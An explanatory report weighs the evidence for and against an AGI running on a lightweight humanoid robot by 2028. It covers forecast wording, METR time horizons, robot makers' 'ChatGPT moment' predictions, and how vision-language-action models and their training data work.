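# Will artificial general intelligence run on lightweight robots by 2028? The evidence for and against

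## What the forecast claims and how it could be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of tasks people can do. When it arrives depends mostly on software. Robot makers want to know when a robot will be able to do useful work in a place it has never seen. In 2026 prominent people gave similar dates for both developments. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, put AGI at 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expected a tipping point for robots within one to two years, as Feng reported in *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption*. Combining the two predictions gives a bolder forecast, that an AGI will run on a small, light robot by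 2028.

No one appears to have published that forecast in those words. The closest is an early 2026 post by Elon Musk, who predicted that several firms, including Tesla, would build AGI and that Tesla would probably be ahead of the others in giving it a "humanoid/atom-shaping form". As quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026), the post gives no date, no robot weight and no location for the computer. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel said in 2024 that human-level AI would most likely come in 2029 or 2030 and possibly in 2027, as Al-Sibai reported in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. He also co-founded the company behind the small robot in GeekWire's *This 3 foot tall robot wants to be your kids classroom buddy*, but he doesn't connect his forecast to the robot in either account.

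The forecast combines claims that people usually make separately, and support for one is not support for the rest. Wang, for instance, discussed shops, services and factories, and put homes last.

### Light robots and the software that drives them

An embodied system senses and acts in the physical world through a robot body. Chinese researchers also use "embodied" for agents in virtual worlds (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, *China's Embodied AI*, 2025), but the forecast concerns physical machines. A humanoid is a robot of roughly human shape. A lightweight robot is one whose weight and battery limit it to a small computer, which in practice means a humanoid of roughly 25 to 40 kg.

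Several lightweight robots are already on sale. In August 2025 Unitree listed the R1 Air, which weighs about 25 kg, at $4,900, and the R1, which has more joints and weighs about 29 kg, at $5,900. Both are 123 cm tall, about as tall as a seven-year-old. The older Unitree G1 weighs 35 kg and cost 99,000 yuan (about $13,800) at its launch in 2024, according to Li and Woo of Reuters. 1X charges $20,000, or $499 a month, for its home robot NEO and promised the first deliveries in 2026. NEO is as tall as an adult, at 168 cm, but weighs only about 30 kg, according to specifications listed by the repair site iFixit.

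These prices do not buy a robot that can keep house. Unitree warns on its sales page that some of the functions shown are still in development, that the humanoid industry is at an early stage, and that private buyers should understand the robots' limits before buying. In *Meet NEO*, Lacsina also calls NEO an early-generation product.

Two kinds of program can drive such a robot, often together. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude, is a large AI model trained mainly on text, images and code, and not designed for robots. It needs a harness, which is software that connects it to a robot's cameras, tools and motors. A robot policy is a program that turns sensor readings into movements. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A policy that turns camera images and a written instruction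 into movements is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) describes workers in exoskeletons who repeat simple movements hundreds of times a day. The owner of a NEO robot can also book an expert from 1X to guide it through a chore it has not been trained to do, and the session supplies data for later training. Anyone checking the forecast therefore has to establish that no one was controlling the robot remotely. Developers also train robots in simulation, where they face the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's performance in simulation and on a physical robot.

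In a zero-shot attempt, a system tries a task for which it has had no demonstrations or training. It may have had plenty of training on other things, as Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) stresses in its account of a VLA from the Chinese company X Square Robot. In-context learning lies between zero-shot work and retraining, because the system works from a few examples given at the time of use while its weights stay unchanged. Stanford University's Movement Lab tried something close to a zero-shot task when it paired a Unitree robot with GPT-6 Astra and had it clean an unfamiliar kitchen, with no training data from that room. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026) describes the trial but gives no success rate.

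### Four conditions

For the forecast to come true, one machine has to meet four conditions at the same time:

1. The model is general enough to count as AGI.
2. It can control a body across unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar places.
3. It does so dependably, outside the laboratory and without a person standing by to rescue it.
4. The computation fits a lightweight robot.

Each can be true without the others. A program might do a paralegal's work flawlessly but be unable to pick up a cup. X Square says that its system sorts parcels in a warehouse for a logistics customer. That is real work, but the company first tuned the system to that site and job, so the example provides little evidence about unfamiliar places. The Stanford kitchen example provides evidence about control of a body but, without a success rate, almost none about dependability.

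The phrase "one machine" also requires the AGI to direct the robot's work. The forecast would still be false if, in 2028, an AGI ran in a data centre while a light robot across town washed dishes under its own specialised policy. The AGI-directed robot could use such a policy for the details of balance and grip, much as a person relies on reflexes.

### What the wording leaves open

"By 2028" could mean before 1 January 2028 or by 31 December 2028, which are about 13 and 25 months from December 2026. The choice of deadline affects which estimates support the forecast. Hassabis's estimate of 2028 or 2029 misses the earlier deadline, and only the 2028 part meets the later one. Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026) gives Wang's August 2026 estimate as two to three years under ideal conditions, which would be August 2028 to August 2029.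 Only his later, shorter estimate includes any of 2027.

"Run on" is even vaguer, because the model could run on a computer inside the robot or on remote servers that receive its camera images over a network and send back instructions. If the forecast means onboard computation, weight is a severe limit, since the computer and its share of the battery have to fit into a 25 to 40 kg body along with the motors and the frame. If remote computation is allowed, weight hardly matters. A 25 kg R1 could use the same data centre as a machine ten times as heavy, and the fourth condition would require little more than a good connection. In the Stanford kitchen, Astra presumably ran on a remote server. Systems that combine a small onboard policy with a large model elsewhere also count as remote, because the general part of the system is not in the robot. An easy way to tell which kind of computation a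 robot depends on is to switch off the network and see whether it carries on.

AGI is the hardest term in the forecast to define, because people disagree about whether it covers physical work. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI research, proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, includes computer programmers and paralegals as well as dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides. To colleagues who might think this test far too difficult, Nilsson replied that people do all of those jobs. The forecasting site Metaculus also includes a robotic assembly task in its definition of a general AI system. By contrast, the "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* covers only work that a remote worker could do with a computer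 and no webcam, and a system passes if it does that work as well as a skilled human.

The disagreement is partly regional. Hannas and colleagues quote the researchers Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin, who say it is widely recognised that embodied AI is either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition. A 2024 guide from China's National Library of Standards grades embodied intelligence in stages, the last of which, G5, is AGI. According to Hannas and colleagues, many American and European scientists and companies look instead to large language models, which learn from text and images and need no body.

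How the four conditions relate depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI includes physical tasks, it requires a capable body, so the first condition cannot hold unless the second does. If AGI means computer work only, a laboratory could correctly announce it in 2027, settling the first condition but not the other three, while no robot could load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home.

### Candidate tests

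A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. For computer work, researchers already have the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Robots in unfamiliar places have no measure that everyone accepts, though there are some well-known proposals.

The most famous test comes from Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, who said in a 2007 interview that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) turned this task into a test and offered it as the embodied equivalent of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

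The robot starts at the door of an ordinary house or flat, where it must ring or knock, explain why it is there, and enter once invited. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot then finds the kitchen, locates the supplies and equipment, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but may not receive physical help. Adams and colleagues add that the robot must follow a pointing finger, avoid pets, cope with having knocked at the wrong door, and work out that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not. They estimate that most ten-year-olds could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

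The test is a very good check on control of a body, but it has gaps elsewhere. The protocol sets no number of homes, pass rate or time limit, so a single lucky success might count. It also doesn't restrict where the computer is, and it covers only one task, making coffee. Adams and colleagues argued that cheating would be extremely difficult, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. That argument was more convincing in 2012 than it is now. The chairman of ACE Robotics, a Chinese start-up, told Reuters that he expects to collect tens of millions of hours of training data within two years, and a company with that much data could plausibly train a robot specifically to make coffee. In any case, the paper treats the test as a milestone that comes before human-level AGI.

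Wang Xingxing's threshold is broader. In August 2026 he said a robot reaches it when it completes roughly 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, guided only by voice or text. A robot could meet this threshold while failing up to 36% of all tasks. Suppose an examiner sets 100 tasks in each of 100 unfamiliar homes, or 10,000 in total. The robot must complete 80 tasks in each of 80 homes, or 6,400. It can fail the other 20 tasks in each of those homes (1,600 failures) and every task in the remaining 20 homes (2,000 more), for a total of 3,600 failures.

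The threshold also doesn't specify who chooses the tasks, how many attempts the robot gets, or whether breaking a glass is as bad as leaving the gas on. The choice of tasks may matter more than the percentages, because with an easy enough list a robot could soon clear 80/80 and still be far from AGI. In November 2026 X Square reported that its VLA had completed 55.1% of 312 tasks on real robots with no tuning for any of them. That is about nine points below Wang's floor of 64%, but the figure is the company's own, and Exame cautions against reading it as the robot's chance of success in a home or a warehouse.

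Other proposals are more demanding and harder to use. Nilsson's employment test covers all of the first condition and much of the second, but he did not say what fraction of jobs a machine must be able to do to pass, and testing it in hundreds of occupations would take enormous effort. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggests testing a robot as a carer for an elderly person. It would have to learn the peculiarities of one person and one house, and keep adapting as the person ages. This is probably the best available test of dependability, but nobody could finish it in 13 months or in 25.

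### The strict and loose versions

No single test covers all four conditions, so a checkable forecast has to combine them. Two versions mark the ends of the range.

| | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Before 1 January 2028 | By 31 December 2028 |
| Generality | The full range of human tasks, physical ones included | The tasks a skilled person does at a computer |
| Control of a body | Ordinary tasks in unfamiliar homes and workplaces, from spoken or written instructions, with no teleoperation | The same |
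| Dependability | As often as a competent adult given the same tasks | 80% of tasks in 80% of places |
| Computation | The whole model on board a robot of about 40 kg or less, with the network off | Remote servers allowed, for a robot of the same weight |

In both versions, the AGI itself directs the robot, and outsiders choose the tasks and places. Any robot that satisfies the strict version also satisfies the loose one, so the loose version is at least as probable.

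Both versions require only one robot design that outsiders can examine, even if the robot is rare or expensive. This is a lenient standard. The ACE chairman expects the breakthrough in robot intelligence by the end of 2027 but thinks broad commercial use will take another four to five years. On his schedule, a forecast about robots in ordinary use would fail under either deadline.

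## The arguments for general intelligence in robots by 2028

Optimists only have to show that one robot design could pass by 2028, and they make five arguments that one will. Three of them form a single case: general-purpose models are on course to do any computer work, a model that general will work out how to control a body, and AI that does research will speed up both steps. The fourth, popular in China, is that physical experience is the way to reach AGI. The fifth is that money, cheap hardware and growing fleets of robots will bring the date forward, whether AGI comes from general-purpose models or from physical experience.

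### Extrapolating from computer work

The most widely quoted trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It indicates how difficult those tasks are, measured by how long people take to do them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

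METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

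If this means a 40-hour horizon and the trend continues, the horizon would be nearly 500 hours, or about 12 working weeks, by 1 January 2028. By the end of 2028 it would be about 4,900 hours, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work. Many people would accept a model with that horizon as an AGI for computer work.

Other measures give similar results. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra leads it with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Top scores on some of the hardest individual benchmarks are now close to the maximum. In December 2024 OpenAI claimed a score of 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, when earlier models could solve hardly any of them.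 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar abstract puzzles. At the model's launch in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might look back on "about this time", and perhaps on this model, as the creation of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

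Shane Legg, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, reached a similar date long before any of these results. Al-Sibai reported that in late 2023 Legg repeated a prediction he had held for more than a decade, that there was a 50/50 chance of AGI by 2028. Legg works for a company that builds such models, but he can't have based the date on their recent success. He was forecasting AGI and did not mention robots.

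These trends may not hold even for all computer work. METR's main tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR also compares the model with a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would be slower than someone who already knew the project. The November update included some less tidy tasks, and the models did worse on them. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review for both results.

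*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, raises a more damaging objection. It argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work than METR's famous charts imply. It adds that OpenAI's internal horizon, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The slower growth matters more than the shorter horizons. If the true horizon is ten times shorter than METR's but grows just as fast, the delay is only about a year, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. If real-world growth is much slower, AGI could easily arrive after 2028.

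The benchmark scores have weaknesses too. No number on the Epoch index corresponds to AGI, and a single score can't show that a model's abilities are uneven. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special harness but 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one, Live Science reported. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, cautions that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules lack the complexity of the real world.

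The bigger problem for robots is that nearly all of this evidence comes from work on a computer. In 2025 METR used existing data to estimate horizons in other fields. In software, science questions and mathematics, the horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system, which METR measured by how far the car drove before the driver had to take over, doubled only about every 20 months.

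In the 25 months to the end of 2028, a 3.6-month doubling time would multiply the horizon by more than 120, and a 20-month doubling time by about 2.4. No one knows which rate household chores will follow. Driving is the closest physical activity in the comparison, but it is an imperfect guide. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, and Tesla's drivers may switch the system on only when conditions suit it.

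METR also gathered data for RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. It assumed that a person would take as long on each of the 18 tasks as the supplied demonstration did, and it took the AI scores from a public leaderboard. METR's findings draw no conclusion about robots from these data. METR said it still wanted RLBench results for each task, to check whether longer tasks are harder for the systems. Longer tasks can be easier, as wiping a large table is far easier than threading a needle. If longer tasks aren't generally harder for the systems, a time horizon for robots wouldn't mean much.

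### From a capable model to a capable body

Optimists therefore need a reason to think that progress on computer work will carry over to robots. They start by pointing out that much of any physical job is mental. A robot clearing a kitchen has to recognise objects, decide what goes where, and notice when something has gone wrong, and general-purpose models already do a lot of this. Optimists then assume that a sufficiently general model can work out the rest, either by writing its own control software or by directing a robot policy. On this view, robots improve whenever general-purpose models do, without a separate breakthrough in robotics.

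Wang Xingxing of Unitree now holds something close to this view. In October 2026 he said that GPT-6 could bring the turning point within a year or two, and that GPT-7, which he expects in 2027, might completely solve the bottlenecks in embodied intelligence (China Daily, *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs*, 2026). In November he said that Unitree's robots could paint and play chess without training for those tasks when directed by models including GPT-6. He showed videos of the painting, which included changing the water for the brushes and mixing pigments (Dir.bg, *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение*), but Unitree gave no live demonstration on stage. The Stanford kitchen trial, which also used GPT-6 Astra, is a less biased source of support, but neither example comes with a success rate.

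The claim is a real prediction only if AGI is defined as the ability to do computer work, because a definition that includes physical tasks makes the claim true by definition, and it is then not evidence about dates.

The best reason to doubt the prediction comes from Wang himself. In August he described a robot that almost grasps an object but cannot correct the last small error because it lacks the final bit of touch feedback. He called this the biggest bottleneck facing embodied AI worldwide, Global Times reported. In November he still called it a "last millimetre" gap and said reasoning and planning were no longer the greatest challenge. If he is right, a model that reasons and plans better seems unlikely to solve the problem.

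Optimists can reply that computer use had much the same problem, which better models proved able to fix. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, though the models had planned well. Models have since become much better at locating items on a screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests that skill, the score rose from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRadar.

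Clicking a button on a screen is only partly comparable to handling an object. The button stays where it is, the computer registers exactly where the click landed, and a missed click usually does no harm. A wet glass can slip, the fingers holding it may be out of the camera's view, and the robot can't undo the breakage. The example gives some reason to expect better aim from better models, but much less reason to expect a better sense of touch, which a model can't acquire from a screen.

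Wang's schedule also depends on another company, OpenAI, releasing GPT-7 on time, and that release could be late for reasons unrelated to robots. Live Science reported that OpenAI has already abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and that AI executives have jointly called for slower progress.

### AI that speeds up research

According to the acceleration argument, if AI can do AI research, each model will help build the next one and AI progress will speed up. The same systems could also write robot software, build simulations and work out why a grasp failed, which would speed up robotics too. Robots would then improve faster in 2027 and 2028 than past rates suggest.

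There is now some direct evidence for the first part. In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to thezvi's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Its uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and it thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. The result surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk and had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

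Thezvi reads this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help, could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He adds that METR saw no clear bottlenecks. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the study that matters most for such an extrapolation. METR's other November results also suggest that one bottleneck might be deciding which experiments are worth doing, since models that can't yet design a useful evaluation may not be good at that.

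Any speed-up that AI has already given to its own development is part of the reason METR's doubling time is now 3.6 months. Extrapolating from that figure and then adding further acceleration risks counting the same progress twice, unless the speed-up keeps growing.

Evidence from robotics is much more limited. Unitree is trying out a system that links coding, training, deployment, testing and feedback in a loop, so that AI can do more of the development. Feng reported that Wang admits people still have to check how the robots move and perform tasks, but expects them to do less of this over time. Unitree has not published a figure for how much time the system saves.

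Even if the loop works, physical trials limit how much it can help. Suppose software work and trials with real machines each take half the time needed to improve a robot. Doubling the speed of the software work would make the whole process only a third faster, and reducing its time to zero would make the process only twice as fast.

Such trials can take a long time. In June 2026, robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot completed more than 64,000 factory tasks during a six-day livestream, with a success rate of 99.99%. To achieve this, the company had to run eight-hour sessions in the middle of the night for a month, its co-founder Yao Maoqing said in Ang's *Humanoids will have their ‘GPT-3.5’ moment within 5 years* (2026). These were factory tasks the company had prepared for, which are far easier than chores in an unfamiliar home.

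A developer can get round this limit by moving the trials into simulation, where they can run faster than real time, but then the sim-to-real gap becomes the problem. The developer can also run thousands of robots at once, which makes the argument depend on fleet size.

### Physical experience as a route to AGI

The arguments so far start with computer work and extend to robots. Many Chinese scientists think the reasoning should start with robots instead. They argue that language models learn from descriptions of the world, which people have already simplified and distorted, whereas human intelligence develops through constant interaction between brain, body and surroundings. A machine that acts in the world gets its information first-hand and finds out immediately when it is wrong. Thousands of robots can also pool what they learn to train a single model.

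Hannas and colleagues document how widespread this view is. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University wrote an article titled "Embodied Intelligence Drives the Realization of AGI". Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University describe large models' lack of physical interaction as a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Wang He also founded the robot company Galbot, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, counts embodied models as only one of three paths to AGI, along with models trained on big data and brain emulation.

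The Chinese state supports the development of embodied intelligence. Beijing's city government named it among the new paths to general AI in May 2023, and the premier's annual work report mentioned it for the first time in March 2025. A Beijing plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 embodied robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). These deployment and output targets don't commit anyone to achieving AGI by 2028. Hannas and colleagues caution that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI, and that much of this research may simply produce more useful robots.

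Progress over the past two years also counts against the strongest version of the view, that all advanced reasoning requires physical experience. In that time, models with no body have gone from failing at difficult mathematics to solving nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Physical experience may still be necessary for physical skill, and perhaps for common sense about objects. A capable robot would then need it, but it might not make the robot better at law or accountancy.

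This argument also undermines the first one. If AGI requires physical experience, METR's horizons and the Epoch index make it look closer than it is, and the date depends on how fast robots can gather that experience. If it doesn't, China's state spending on embodied AI produces better robots but no shortcut to AGI. Optimists can reasonably say that two possible routes are better than one, but they can't treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

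### Money, prices and fleets

Whichever route is right, more money and more robots should help. Unitree raised about 6.1 billion yuan ($904 million) when it listed in Shanghai in August 2026 and plans to spend part of it on the AI that lets a robot interpret its surroundings and act on them, according to Hindustan Times' *Robot week in China* (2026). Hardware has also become cheaper. Unitree priced the R1 at 39,900 yuan in 2025, about 60% less than the G1 cost at its launch a year earlier, and its competitor EngineAI announced a robot starting at 38,500 yuan, according to Insider.gr's *Unitree*, which draws on Bloomberg's coverage.

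Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly. China made about 20,000 in 2025 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and a vice-minister of industry expected over 100,000 for the whole year, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). The bank JPMorgan, however, expected worldwide shipments of only 60,000 in 2026, rising to 1.75 million by 2030.

Optimists connect these numbers to intelligence through scaling laws, the regular improvements in language models as developers trained larger networks on more data. Yao told Ang that most teams in the industry expect embodied AI to follow the same pattern. If they are right, a larger fleet will collect more data, developers will use the data to train better models, and companies will sell more robots as the models improve.

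The number of robots in use is a poor measure of how much useful experience they provide, because that depends on what they do. More than 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025 were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC figures in Global Times' *Humanoid robots' 'ChatGPT moment' could come by 2027* (2026). Robots used for data collection are much more valuable for training than robots that dance, which teach a model very little about tasks such as laundry. At the World Robot Conference in August, two humanoids boxed while another robot nearby spent nearly two minutes trying to fold a T-shirt before its handler stepped in, The Straits Times reported in *From boxing to folding shirts*.

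In October 2026 Unitree's shares cost about 388 times its annual earnings per share, against an industry average of about 40, but this also doesn't show that investors have seen evidence of an early breakthrough. The company warned them about immature technology and uncertain demand. The research firm Gartner predicted in January that fewer than 20 companies worldwide would have humanoids in production-stage manufacturing and supply-chain work by 2028. That forecast isn't about AGI and doesn't rule out a single prototype that has it, but it suggests that the cycle of more sales and better data may only be starting when the deadline arrives.

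### What the robot makers predict

The people who run robot companies have seen more of this technology than almost anyone else. The dates they predict are for a "ChatGPT moment", the industry's term for when robots become useful enough at unfamiliar tasks for mass adoption.

| Speaker and company | Said in | Expected date | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Qian, X Square Robot | November 2026 | About a year | A breakthrough on the scale of GPT, with no figure attached |
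| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | October 2026 | One to two years, then one to three | About 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings |
| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics | 2026 | End of 2027, with four to five more years to spread | A breakthrough in robot intelligence |
| Wang He, Galbot | July 2026 | End of 2028 | 70 to 80% success on tasks without specific training |
| Yao Maoqing, AgiBot | September 2026 | Three to five years | 80 to 90% success on common, everyday tasks |

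Yao's range runs from September 2029 to September 2031 and misses both deadlines. Wang He's date meets only the later one.

Wang Xingxing's change of mind has attracted the most attention, and some accounts exaggerate it. TechRadar wrote that in August he had thought the breakthrough could take a decade. In the original Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots*, he said two to three years in an optimistic scenario and five to ten at the latest. His best case therefore moved by about one year between August and October. The larger change is that he stopped mentioning the slow scenario. Ten days after his most confident statement, he gave a range of one to three years, with 2027 as the earliest date, according to a Lianhe Zaobao report cited by Global Times.

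He had been about as optimistic before. In August 2025 he gave one to three years at the earliest and three to five at the latest, and said the industry had enough data but lacked the right model design, according to 조's *중 유니트리 “빠르면 3년내 로봇산업 ‘챗GPT 모먼트’* (2025). That November he spoke of one or two years, and gave the example of a humanoid that, a year later, could walk into a conference hall it had never seen and fetch someone a glass of water, according to 鉅亨網's *具身智能即將爆發！*. GPT-6 seems to have restored his earlier confidence after a more cautious summer. It has also changed his view of what was missing, from a new design for robot models to a better general-purpose model from OpenAI.

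All five speakers gain if customers and investors expect a breakthrough soon. Unitree is publicly traded, AgiBot is considering a listing in Hong Kong, and the other three run young companies in a field that depends on patient investors. This is a reason to discount their dates, but it can't explain why Yao, whose company sold more humanoids than any other in the first half of 2026, is years more cautious than his competitors. Wang Dong, co-founder of the chipmaker Moore Threads, also has a commercial interest, because his company sells chips to the field. He thinks embodied AI is behind expectations because data is scarce and hardware is expensive, Dir.bg reported.

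Even if the earliest of these dates is right, a ChatGPT moment requires much less than AGI. The robot Wang He describes could fail at up to three in ten everyday tasks, and the one Wang Xingxing describes could fail at more than a third of what it is asked to do. Neither would have to do a paralegal's work or learn a new trade. ChatGPT changed the industry when it appeared in late 2022, but hardly anyone considered it an AGI. GPT-6 Astra came nearly four years later, and experts still dispute whether it qualifies as AGI. If robots had their ChatGPT moment at the end of 2027 and then improved at the same pace, they would reach the equivalent of Astra in late 2031.

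The robot makers' forecasts are directly relevant to the loose version of the 2028 forecast, which requires success at 80% of tasks in 80% of places. A robot that met Wang Xingxing's threshold by the end of 2028 would meet that requirement. But the forecast also requires the model directing the robot to do the full range of skilled computer work, and none of the five has promised that.

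## How robots learn skills, and whether data and touch are the limit

The robot makers' dates all depend on robots doing tasks they weren't trained to do. Many developers hope to achieve this with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which use the same approach as chatbots of training one large network on a lot of varied data and then giving it new tasks. Some critics say there is far too little data from robots. Others think the data leaves out touch, or that the approach is wrong for machines that handle objects.

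### How a vision-language-action model works

The start-up Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, one of the best-documented VLAs, in April 2026. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*, they started with Gemma 3, a network with about 4 billion weights that had already learned from images and text, so it could recognise a fridge and make sense of an instruction about its door. They then attached a smaller network of 860 million weights, called the action expert, which produces the movements.

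The next step needs recordings of robots at work. Usually a person teleoperates a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and motor commands, and someone adds a written instruction. Training adjusts the network's weights so that, given the images and instruction from one moment, the commands that actually followed become more probable. It maximises (approximately, in π0.7's case) the average of log π(a | o, C) over all the recordings. Here a is the next short run of commands, o is what the robot has just observed, C is the instruction and anything else supplied with it, and π(a | o, C) is the probability the network assigns to a when given o and C. This trains the robot to imitate the recorded commands, with no reward for finishing the task.

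Once trained, the robot repeats a short cycle:

1. Up to four cameras supply images, including a few from the last several seconds, and the robot reads the positions of its joints.
2. The large network processes these together with the instruction.
3. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 movement commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so this "chunk" covers one second.
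4. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new chunk based on fresh images.

The robot looks again two or three times a second, so it can react when a cloth slips, but a one-second chunk is too short to plan a task like making toast. For longer jobs, a second network of the same design, or a person speaking aloud, breaks the task into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can also draw what the cameras should see when the step is complete. The picture can show how to grip the handle, which the words leave out.

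When a robot trained by imitation makes a small error, it ends up in a situation that the demonstrations never covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Physical Intelligence admits that it is fairly easy to get a VLA to succeed some of the time but hard to make it reliable.

### Where the training data comes from

Developers have several ways to collect data, and the cheapest ones leave out the most about physical contact.

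| Source | Main cost | What it fails to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and a skilled operator for every hour recorded | Most of what a person would feel when doing the task by hand |
| Wearable equipment | A person's time and a special rig | Forces and touch, unless the rig has sensors for them |
| Human video | Very little, since much of it already exists | Exact movements in three dimensions, and all forces |
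| Simulation | Computing time and the work of building scenes | Real friction, contact and small changes of shape |
| Practice on real robots | Robots, supervision and time | Tasks the robot is still too poor at to attempt |

Teleoperation gives the most direct match between what a robot sees and what it should do, but it takes a lot of labour. For one experiment, Ai and colleagues recruited ten operators from the company's most experienced 2%, which implies that it had at least 500. The recordings are also crude. The roboticist Benjie Holson points out that operators get no force feedback at the wrists, have no sense of touch, and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. He guesses the resulting precision is about 1 to 3 cm. His colleague Rodney Brooks quotes these criticisms in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* and agrees with all of them.

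Wearable equipment lets people collect training data with only part of a robot, or none. Tesla has workers do chores wearing helmets and backpacks that carry five cameras, which is cheap but records only images. A group at MIT has built a rig that records more. A robot hand sits about 10 cm from the wearer's hand and copies its movements. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the wearer feels the resistance at its joints. Brooks considers this a step forward, though it does not record the forces in the wearer's arm.

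Human video is by far the largest source of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg writes that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it. He says recovering precise finger movements from flat images is extremely difficult, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Even a perfect reconstruction would leave out the forces. In McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics*, the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus gives the example of bumping into a fridge, which pushes back with a force that video does not record.

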